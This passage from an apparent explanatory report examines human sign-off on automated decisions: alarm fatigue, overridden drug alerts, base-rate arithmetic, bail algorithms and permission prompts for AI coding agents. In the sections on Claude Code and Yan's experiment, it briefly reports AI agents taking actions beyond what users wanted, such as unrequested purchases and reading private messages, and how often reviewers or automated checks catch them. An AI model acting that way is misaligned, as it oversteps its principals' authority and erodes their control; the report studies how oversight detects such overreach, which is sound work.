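Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. The monitors sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself, only 12 true episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died. A nurse who ignored all the ventricular tachycardia alarms would have been right more than 99% of the time but would have missed all 12 emergencies.

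Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. They describe a death that made the news in 2010. A monitor had repeatedly signalled the patient's low heart rate before a cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing it. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty studies reported negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some hospitals, nurses had turned the alarms off.

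### Drug alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software alerts doctors to allergies, high doses and drugs that interact. Doctors can override an alert by going ahead with the order. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Doctors may override an alert they have considered, and the most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

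In many of these studies, pharmacists or doctors reviewed the records and assessed whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Overrides of allergy alerts were usually appropriate (63% to 100%), but for drug interaction alerts the share ranged from 0% to 95%. Each research team set its own criteria, which probably explains some of the variation.

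The 29% comes from alerts about drugs that are unsafe for patients with weak kidneys, the same danger as in the discharge example. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 78% of 4,120 such alerts. Reviewers examined 289 of the overrides and judged 85 (29%) appropriate. Prescribers who triggered more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who triggered fewer. Alarm fatigue could explain this difference, but some prescribers may instead trigger more alerts because they disagree with the rule and keep prescribing the drug.

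Irrelevant alerts are at least as common a problem. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that only 28 of the 382 medication alerts researchers checked were clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts may be higher among all alerts.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined two possible causes of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which a doctor gets too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless. The other is that she pays less attention to an alert as she gets used to it. The researchers analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

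Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months.

These results support the overload explanation, but they compare different clinicians, whose patients and habits also differed. Ancker and colleagues also cite contrary evidence. In one earlier study, doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

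### Why most alerts about a rare problem are false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alerts when it looks for something rare. Suppose a hospital installs software that flags 90% of wrong discharge recommendations and 5% of correct ones. The table shows what the doctor would see in 10,000 recommendations at different base error rates.

| Base error rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
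|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

In every row, the software flags 90% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the correct ones. At a 1% error rate, 10,000 recommendations include 100 wrong ones and 9,900 correct ones, so the software raises 90 true alerts and 495 false ones. For at least half of the alerts to be true at that error rate, it could flag no more than about 0.9% of the correct recommendations.

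The same arithmetic applies to a real alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released the tool in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic and the researchers disagreed partly because they defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

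Tests of the original tool gave very different results at different hospitals. A common measure is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would give a value of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports values from 0.47 to 0.83 for the original tool.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, where it scored between 0.82 and 0.92. It beat the original at every site. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

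At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the new version scored highest, 1.8% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, and the tool flagged about 4% of those who did not. Among 10,000 such patients, the tool would correctly flag 108 and wrongly flag about 393. Because it recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, it can also flag the same patient repeatedly. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeats for eight hours after each alert greatly reduces the number of alerts, but it does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

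By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

### Ignoring alerts on purpose

A doctor who ignores most of her alerts may be acting sensibly. Suppose she needs ten minutes to investigate each alert about a discharge. At a 1% error rate, she would spend 97.5 hours on the 585 alerts in the table and find up to 90 errors, or about 65 minutes per error. That is probably worthwhile if a wrong discharge could kill someone. At a 0.1% error rate, she would spend more than nine hours per error, and her other patients would probably benefit more from that time.

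The answer also depends on how much harm the alert could prevent. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from 2023, of which doctors overrode 98.9%. Opioid painkillers triggered more alerts than any other type of drug, and the overridden alerts most often warned of itching, rash and nausea. A doctor who knows that morphine once made a patient itch, but gives it to him for severe pain, has weighed the warning and decided correctly.

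A doctor who dismisses alerts without taking in their content may have the same override rate as one who ignores them on purpose, so the rate alone is not enough to tell them apart. A better test is whether a doctor's response changes with the content of the alert.

By that test, the doctors in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* were paying attention. The alerts concerned patients whose genes make them slow to break down some common painkillers. Doctors accepted about 96% of the alerts when the patient had not yet had a painkiller of this kind, and 40% when the patient had. The results for the 2023 allergy alerts look worse, since doctors overrode 98.5% of warnings about life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for other reactions. But the doctors may still have read these warnings, because a warning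 is false if the patient has since taken the drug safely, however serious the reaction it describes.

Clinicians dismiss some alerts because they appear at a bad time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one clinician explained that alerts often appear as soon as someone opens a patient's chart. A person who has opened it for a specific purpose will not stop to update the patient's resuscitation status. Dismissing the alert is reasonable at that moment, but the person may then forget to make the update.

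Deliberately ignoring alerts can also turn into inattention. A doctor who has dismissed a hundred useless alerts may start dismissing new ones before she has read them.

### One dangerous command

Software developers who use AI agents face the same problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can change files and run commands on a user's computer, and for a long time it asked permission by default before doing so. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people handle these requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The command appeared only in the prompt's text, so approving it did no damage.

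The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check let through.

About 17% of testers caught the dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The vigilance decrement or a growing expectation that every prompt is harmless may well have contributed to the fall. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and Anthropic apparently did not randomise session length. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

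The testers were not working in their own codebases, and a developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and developers in the middle of a real project may be more hurried. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify replacing most permission prompts with the automated check. The 89% does not measure how often the check blocks harmless commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents but missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

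In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the commands were unacceptable. When the agent submits a plan for approval, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single prompts, so they are clearly willing to refuse the agent when they have an opinion about what it proposes. However, a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans.

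Many people avoid approval prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and some nurses similarly turned off the alarms on wearable monitors.

### What developers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who read each request before deciding said that it "really is exhausting".

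They also said they checked some requests more carefully than others. In the survey, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent was confined to an isolated environment, where a mistake could do little harm, much as a doctor may sensibly override a warning about itching.

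Respondents may have overstated how careful they are. Almost half said they read requests carefully, yet about six in seven of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The samples are different, and Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through their own contacts and social media. But the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message also described a more careful standard than they had followed.

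### Asking less often

If too many prompts are the problem, people might do better to settle some decisions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

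One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven that went too far, for the person to decide. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How permission worked | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked |
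|---|---|---|
| Person decided every action | 18 | 60% |
| AI model referred some actions to the person | 10 | 54% |
| Person wrote rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excess actions than people who decided every time (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference between the rule-writers and the group with the AI model was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

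The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent those decisions back to them during the day. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133 when asked. The rule-writers approved two-thirds of the excess actions they saw, while people who decided everything one at a time approved 40%. Yan's experiment cannot show why. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already protected themselves, although they did not report feeling more in control than the other groups.

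Neither group with fewer prompts was better at refusing actions the agent should not take. This counts against the idea that fewer prompts are enough to make people careful. But even the group that answered all 18 prompts spent only about two and a half minutes on them, so a shorter list had little fatigue to relieve.

The excess actions were also much milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, and some people may have welcomed them. Of the 34 people asked about every action, 30 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. No real money or data was at stake. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the rule-writing group, so assignment was not fully random.

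### Alerts that people act on

Removing alerts that carry no new information does not make patients less safe. One patient in San Francisco set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate of 130 to 135, and the alarm limit was 130. Drew and colleagues point out that a nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the rhythm alarm into a silent message. In the New York clinics, about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within a year, so they are also obvious candidates for removal.

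Hospitals can also reduce the number of alerts by requiring stronger evidence before one appears, but then they miss more real cases. At the setting Wong and colleagues tested, the new sepsis tool already missed 40% of cases, and most of its alerts were false. To reduce both missed cases and false alerts, a hospital needs a more accurate detector or a narrower question. The painkiller alerts covered a narrow question, since they appeared only when a genetic test had shown a specific risk. Doctors kept paying attention to them, accepting 60% in both 2020 and 2024.

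*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, lists other remedies that have proved feasible at single sites. Hospitals can rank alerts by severity, require doctors to give a reason for overriding a serious one, or use software that learns from each prescriber's responses which alerts to suppress. Such software could hide the wrong alerts. If it had learned from the prescribers who overrode warnings about weak kidneys, mostly without good reason, it would have stopped showing those warnings. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn designers of AI agents not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

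The strongest evidence that AI alerts can help comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a language-model tool that checks a clinician's notes, diagnosis and treatment during the visit. A green tick means the tool found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert marks a serious concern and stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it.

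Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of visits in which the tool initially raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the problems it flagged. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which made the underlying model. Because the physicians judged written records, some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than in the care.

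Penda had worked to avoid alarm fatigue. Clinicians had to request advice from an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Early tests of the new version produced too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories, so the team made the rule for those alerts more lenient. It also fixed a fault that could trigger a new red alert when a clinician acknowledged an existing one. The tool's benefit grew after managers began encouraging clinicians to use it.

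The clinics also had many errors to find. The reported reductions imply that, without the tool, about a third of visits contained a diagnostic error and more than half contained a treatment error. When errors are that common, even a moderately accurate detector is right often enough to be worth reading. AI Consult also checked clinicians' own decisions, whereas the doctor who signs off on discharges is checking the AI. Her hospital could copy the three colours, but if only 1% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, most of the red alerts will probably be false.

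## When does sign-off remove errors, and when does it add them?

When an AI correctly recommends sending a patient home, a doctor who acts on a false alert may keep the patient in hospital. Her review then adds an error, so the catch rate alone can't show whether sign-off makes decisions safer. That also depends on the false override rate, which is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer changes to wrong ones, and on how many correct and wrong recommendations she sees.

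### The error rate after review

Let p be the base error rate, h the catch rate and f the false override rate. A reviewer may reject a wrong recommendation and then pick another wrong answer, so let c be the chance that the reviewer replaces a caught error with a right answer.

A share p of recommendations start out wrong. The reviewer catches h of these and corrects c of the ones she catches, so p(1 − hc) stay wrong. The remaining share, 1 − p, start out right, and she spoils f of them. Adding the two gives the error rate after review:

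error rate = p(1 − hc) + (1 − p)f

Without review, the error rate would be p. Review therefore lowers it only if phc is greater than (1 − p)f, that is, if the reviewer corrects more recommendations than she spoils.

Suppose the reviewer corrects 30% of the AI's errors and changes 1% of its correct recommendations to wrong ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 recommendations from a weaker AI and from a better one.

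| | Base error rate 5% | Base error rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong ones she repairs | 150 | 30 |
| Correct ones she spoils | 95 | 99 |
| Wrong after review | 445 | 169 |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns, but the better AI gives her far fewer errors to correct and slightly more correct recommendations to wrongly override. She removes more errors than she adds only if her false override rate is below about 1.6% with the weaker AI and about 0.3% with the better one. At her actual rates, sign-off reduces total errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 3.2% of the time.

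A discharge decision has only two options, so a doctor who rejects the wrong one is left with the right one. In that case c, the share of caught errors that end in the right answer, is 1. A doctor who rejects a wrong drug dose can still choose another wrong dose. If c is only 0.5, she corrects 75 of the weaker AI's errors but spoils 95 correct recommendations, so total errors rise from 500 to 520.

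The reviewer's catch rate and false override rate will probably both fall as the AI improves and she comes to expect fewer errors. If she adjusts perfectly, she does no net harm. At a 1% error rate, the ideal doctor in the earlier signal-detection example would stop about ten errors in 10,000 recommendations and add about five. The danger is that a reviewer keeps overriding the AI as readily as she did before it improved.

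Few experiments on automation bias give a break-even point as low as 3.2%. At their rates in the mammography test, the very experienced radiologists would improve only a system that was wrong more than 28% of the time. This figure probably overstates the harm they would do in a clinic, because choosing a neighbouring category may not change a patient's care.

### When some errors do more harm

The formula counts every error equally, but some errors do more harm than others. Suppose all 10,000 recommendations are to send a patient home. If the doctor approves a wrong one, a sick patient leaves hospital, and if she overrides a correct one, a healthy patient stays an unnecessary night. With the better AI, she prevents 30 wrong discharges but causes 99 unnecessary nights, which raises the number of errors from 100 to 169. Her review is still worth having if a wrong discharge does more than 3.3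 times as much harm as an unnecessary night.

The result also depends on which 30 wrong discharges she catches. Suppose ten of the 100 would each do as much harm as 100 unnecessary nights, and the other 90 as much as one night each. The total harm before review is then equal to 1,090 unnecessary nights. With the same 30% catch rate, the total after review, including the nights she adds, falls to 367 if she catches eight of the ten most serious errors, falls to 862 if she catches three, and rises to 1,159 if she catches none of them.

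A doctor who visits the ward has a fair chance of catching the most serious errors, because very ill patients often look ill. Reviewers who see only a number may not have that advantage. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an online experiment in which 292 people made predictions using a recommendation from an algorithm or another participant. Some could adjust the recommendation, while others had to accept it. People were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was least accurate, and the option to adjust made the final decisions less accurate. That option also made people more willing to use the algorithm, which may be one reason organisations offer it.

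### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are closely relevant to sign-off.

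People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is demanding because choosing the better performer after seeing the results also selects for some luck.

The average combines gains and losses, as the formula would suggest. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. The heart-sound experiment fits this pattern, since participants scored below the AI while it was still reliable.

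Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with one team's experiments on separate tasks. The experiments used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI's own error rate was 27% in both tasks. In the bird task, people reduced it to 10%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. In the hotel review task, they raised it to 31%, so they must have changed at least 5.5% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. This hypothesis would explain why the same arrangement helped in one task and hurt in the other.

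The losses came mainly from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, such as whether to approve a patient's discharge. When people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain was not statistically significant. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

Results varied greatly between experiments, and the researchers could explain only part of the variation. The experiments also predate the strongest current models. With more capable AI, adding a person would lower performance on more tasks, unless the person knows something the AI does not.

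### Editing a draft that is already good

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested how people's work changes as the AI improves. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experienced people in the same field graded the results out of seven.

On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with AI about 4.35. Merali also had graders score answers that 11 of the models produced alone. Those grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the best models averaged more than 6. But people who worked with stronger models got no better grades than people who worked with weaker ones. Users improved on models that would have scored about 3.5 alone, but handed in worse answers than models that would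 have scored 5 or 6.

There is fairly good evidence that human involvement cancelled most of the stronger models' advantage. The estimated effect of a tenfold increase in computing power on people's grades ranges from a loss of 0.33 points to a gain of 0.27 (95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error). That range includes a modest gain but excludes the half point that the models gained alone.

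It is less clear that people spoiled good drafts, because they worked with a chatbot on a task of their own and did not receive a finished answer to approve or reject. Some may have asked for help with only part of the task, or described it badly, and so never seen an answer as good as the one the model wrote alone. Anyone who did get a good answer had a reason to keep it, since a grade of five or more doubled their pay from $15 to $30, but people who scored 3.52 on their own may have struggled to recognise one.

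### Judges who overrule an algorithm

When the police arrest someone in the United States, a judge decides whether that person will wait for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 such cases in a large city whose judges receive a computer-generated risk score and a recommendation. The 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

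It is hard to tell whether an override was right. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime on the street, so nobody finds out what he would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got around this by studying a court that assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Among defendants with similar scores, the cases of judges who released nearly everyone show how often the whole group misses court or gets arrested again. The researchers extrapolated from those cases to estimate what would have happened if each judge had followed the algorithm. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, that meant releasing the 80% with the lowest scores.

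On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Because the comparison holds the number of releases fixed, each additional released defendant who missed court or was rearrested also meant one more defendant in jail who would have done neither. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

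The remaining 10%, about six judges, beat the algorithm. They had similar experience, politics and demographics to the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. Their advantage seems to come from how they used facts the algorithm did not have.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found a result more favourable to human judgment. In a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge chose between cash bail, where the defendant must deposit money to be released, and release on a signature. The judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in about half the cases and rejected about a quarter of those recommendations, usually to spare the defendant cash bail.

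The judge's review improved on the algorithm. Following the algorithm every time would have imposed cash bail on substantially more people who would have stayed out of trouble, and would have produced more errors overall when the outcome to prevent was new violent crime. But the judge did about as well without seeing the recommendations, so the court gained little from having the algorithm. These results come from interim data.

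The two studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, so a judge gets no credit for correcting a system that is too harsh overall. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while the judge imposed it in about a quarter. Much of the judge's advantage may have come from this general leniency, and a court could get the same benefit by changing the algorithm's threshold.

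Ben-Michael and colleagues also show that the choice between the judge and the algorithm depends on the harm assigned to each kind of error. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, the evidence favours the judge when an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a release on signature that ends in a missed date. If the aim is to prevent violent crime, the evidence favours the judge even when an unnecessary cash bail is only 0.35 times as bad as a release on signature that ends in a violent crime. People who agree on all the facts may therefore disagree about whether the judge should make the final decision.

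Studies from other fields lean towards the less favourable result. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. They also cite Abaluck and colleagues, who found that differences between patients did not justify most of doctors' departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat. Finkelstein and colleagues, however, found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more about when a guideline does not apply.

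### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* gives the classic example of when to override a prediction. Suppose a formula predicts, from a professor's habits, that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore even an excellent formula, because broken legs are too rare for it to have taken them into account.

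Doctors do seem to have information of this kind. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) examines emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, whom doctors must admit or send home. A standard score estimates each patient's risk from nine facts. If doctors can tell higher-risk from lower-risk patients among those with the same nine facts, they must be using other information. The study found strong evidence that they do this, although the score did about as well as the doctors overall and arguably better.

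A system that is better than the reviewer on average can still benefit from her judgment. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) gives the example of two patients with identical chest X-rays, only one of whom has a partly collapsed lung. Software that sees only the X-rays must treat them alike, but a doctor who has examined both patients may be able to tell them apart. It is hard to know when to rely on the reviewer, though. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) analyses 2,893 patients with the same kind of bleeding and warns that searching for those who would benefit most from a doctor's assessment involves so many comparisons that some results will look convincing by chance.

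Reviewers also have to tell a broken leg from a weaker reason for doubt. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and in 50 cases the doctor learns a fact that makes the recommendation 90% likely to be wrong. If she overrides only those 50, she repairs 45 errors and adds five, leaving 60. Now suppose that in another 100 cases she notices something that makes an error ten times as likely as usual, which raises the chance of an error from 1% to only 10%. If she overrides those recommendations too, she repairs ten more errors but adds 90, leaving 140.

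If both kinds of error do equal harm, she should override only when the AI is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong discharge is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary night, a 10% chance that the discharge is wrong is enough to justify overriding it. Asking for a blood test or a second look at the patient may be better than accepting or overriding, since it could strengthen a weak doubt.

The less skilled judges in Angelova and colleagues' study went wrong by giving too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to serious warning signs in the case report. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while awaiting trial. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled put far more on demographic factors such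 as race.

Meehl's argument applies only to facts that the AI lacks. The bleeding score used nine facts, which left doctors plenty to add. An AI that reads all 400 entries in a patient's record leaves a doctor less to add, mostly what she learns at the bedside or on the phone with the patient's family. If the hospital feeds those observations into the AI, her advantage will shrink further.

### What an organisation has to measure

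An approval leaves the AI's answer unchanged, so only overrides can change the number of errors. A hospital can therefore tell whether review helps without knowing the base error rate or the catch rate. It needs independent doctors to judge every overridden case without knowing which answer came from the AI. Review removed errors overall if the reviewer was right and the AI wrong in more of these cases than the reverse. Cases where both were wrong don't affect the result.

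In the earlier example, the reviewer of the better AI made 129 overrides, of which only 30 were right, and the reviewer of the weaker AI made 245, of which 150 were right. Auditing either set would show fairly clearly whether the reviewer was removing errors or adding them, but counting the overrides would not. A manager who saw only the total of 129 might well take it as proof that the reviewer was doing her job.

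Finding out how many errors still get through takes more work. The reviewer of the better AI approved 9,871 recommendations, of which 70 were wrong. If independent doctors checked a random 500 of these, they would expect to find three or four errors, too few for a precise estimate. The hospital still needs this check because a reviewer who never overrides anything adds no errors and would look harmless in an audit of overrides.

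When a doctor overrides the AI and keeps a patient in hospital, no one can see what would have happened if the patient had gone home, as with the jailed defendants. Independent doctors can give an opinion, but they may repeat the original reviewer's mistake. If a rota assigns patients to doctors roughly at random, the hospital can compare readmissions and length of stay between doctors who override often and those who rarely do. It could also randomly choose which cases come with a recommendation, as in Dane County, and use the results to estimate a range for how well the AI would have done alone.

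Such comparisons are more informative about a group of reviewers than about any one of them. A doctor who reviews a dozen discharges on each of 220 working days and overrides 1.3% of them makes about 34 overrides a year. If half of those were right, the margin of error on that share would be about 17 percentage points either way. The 62 judges averaged about 110 overrides each, and Angelova and colleagues still considered most of the individual estimates too imprecise to identify the good judges reliably.

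The audit should also record how serious each repaired or added error was, and the hospital should agree on how to weigh the errors before it sees the results. Otherwise, people who want to keep or drop review can choose weights that support their position.

A hospital has to repeat these measurements whenever the AI changes. Suppose an update halves the weaker AI's error rate from 5% to 2.5%, while the reviewer still catches 30% of errors and spoils 1% of correct recommendations. Errors after review fall from 445 to about 273 per 10,000 recommendations, but the updated AI made only 250 before review, so the reviewer now adds about 23 errors.

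## What do a second reviewer and other designs add?

If one reviewer misses many errors, an organisation can add another. Hospitals often ask two nurses to check a high-risk medicine, and some laws require two people to confirm an AI's result. A second reviewer helps only to the extent that they catch errors the first missed.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose two doctors each miss 60% of an AI's wrong discharge recommendations, and a patient goes home only if both approve. If their misses are unrelated, the second doctor misses 60% of the errors that got past the first, so 36% get past both. The catch rate rises from 40% to 64%.

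In practice, reviewers tend to have correlated misses, meaning that they miss the same errors more often than chance would predict. Let m be the share of errors each doctor misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The share that both miss is then:

missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m at 0.6 and ρ at 0.5, this gives 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 48%.

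| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 52% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |

Two doctors' misses can have a correlation of 0.5 even if the doctors never speak to each other. Suppose three in seven wrong recommendations come from faults that nobody could see in the record, such as the misfiled potassium result, and each doctor independently misses 30% of the rest. Each doctor then misses 60% of all the errors, and both miss 48%. A third doctor would lower the share that everyone misses only to 44%, and adding more doctors who read the same record could not lower it below about 43%.

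Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. The reviewer in the earlier example corrected 30 of the better AI's errors in 10,000 recommendations but introduced 99 new ones. Two such reviewers working independently would correct 51 errors and introduce 197 if either could overrule the AI. If both had to agree before overruling it, they would correct only nine and introduce one. When the two disagree, a third person could do better than either rule if they can tell which reviewer is right.

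### Why reviewers miss the same errors

If an AI-written summary leaves out a drug order, two doctors who read the same summary will both miss it. If they trained in the same hospital, they may also choose the same twenty entries to check. Giving one of them the full record, or asking a pharmacist to be the second reviewer, would make the two reviewers less likely to miss the same things.

People may also check less carefully because they know someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people cross-checked an automated system, either alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. Partners who expected the researchers to evaluate only the team made fewer cross-checks than people working alone. Each partner found 25% fewer failures, and the two together did no better than one person.

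Reduced effort alone would not usually cancel the benefit of a partner. If a person working alone caught 40% of failures and each partner caught 30%, two independent partners would still catch 51% between them. So the partners probably missed many of the same failures, unless people working alone already found so many that a partner had little to add. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well individually as people working alone, and the team did better than one person. A hospital could record each doctor's answer separately and tell her how often she was right.

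### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have used double checks for decades, but the second check is rarely independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of those (1%) got an independent one. Most (92.5%) got what the researchers call a primed check, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, such as "that's five millilitres, isn't it?"

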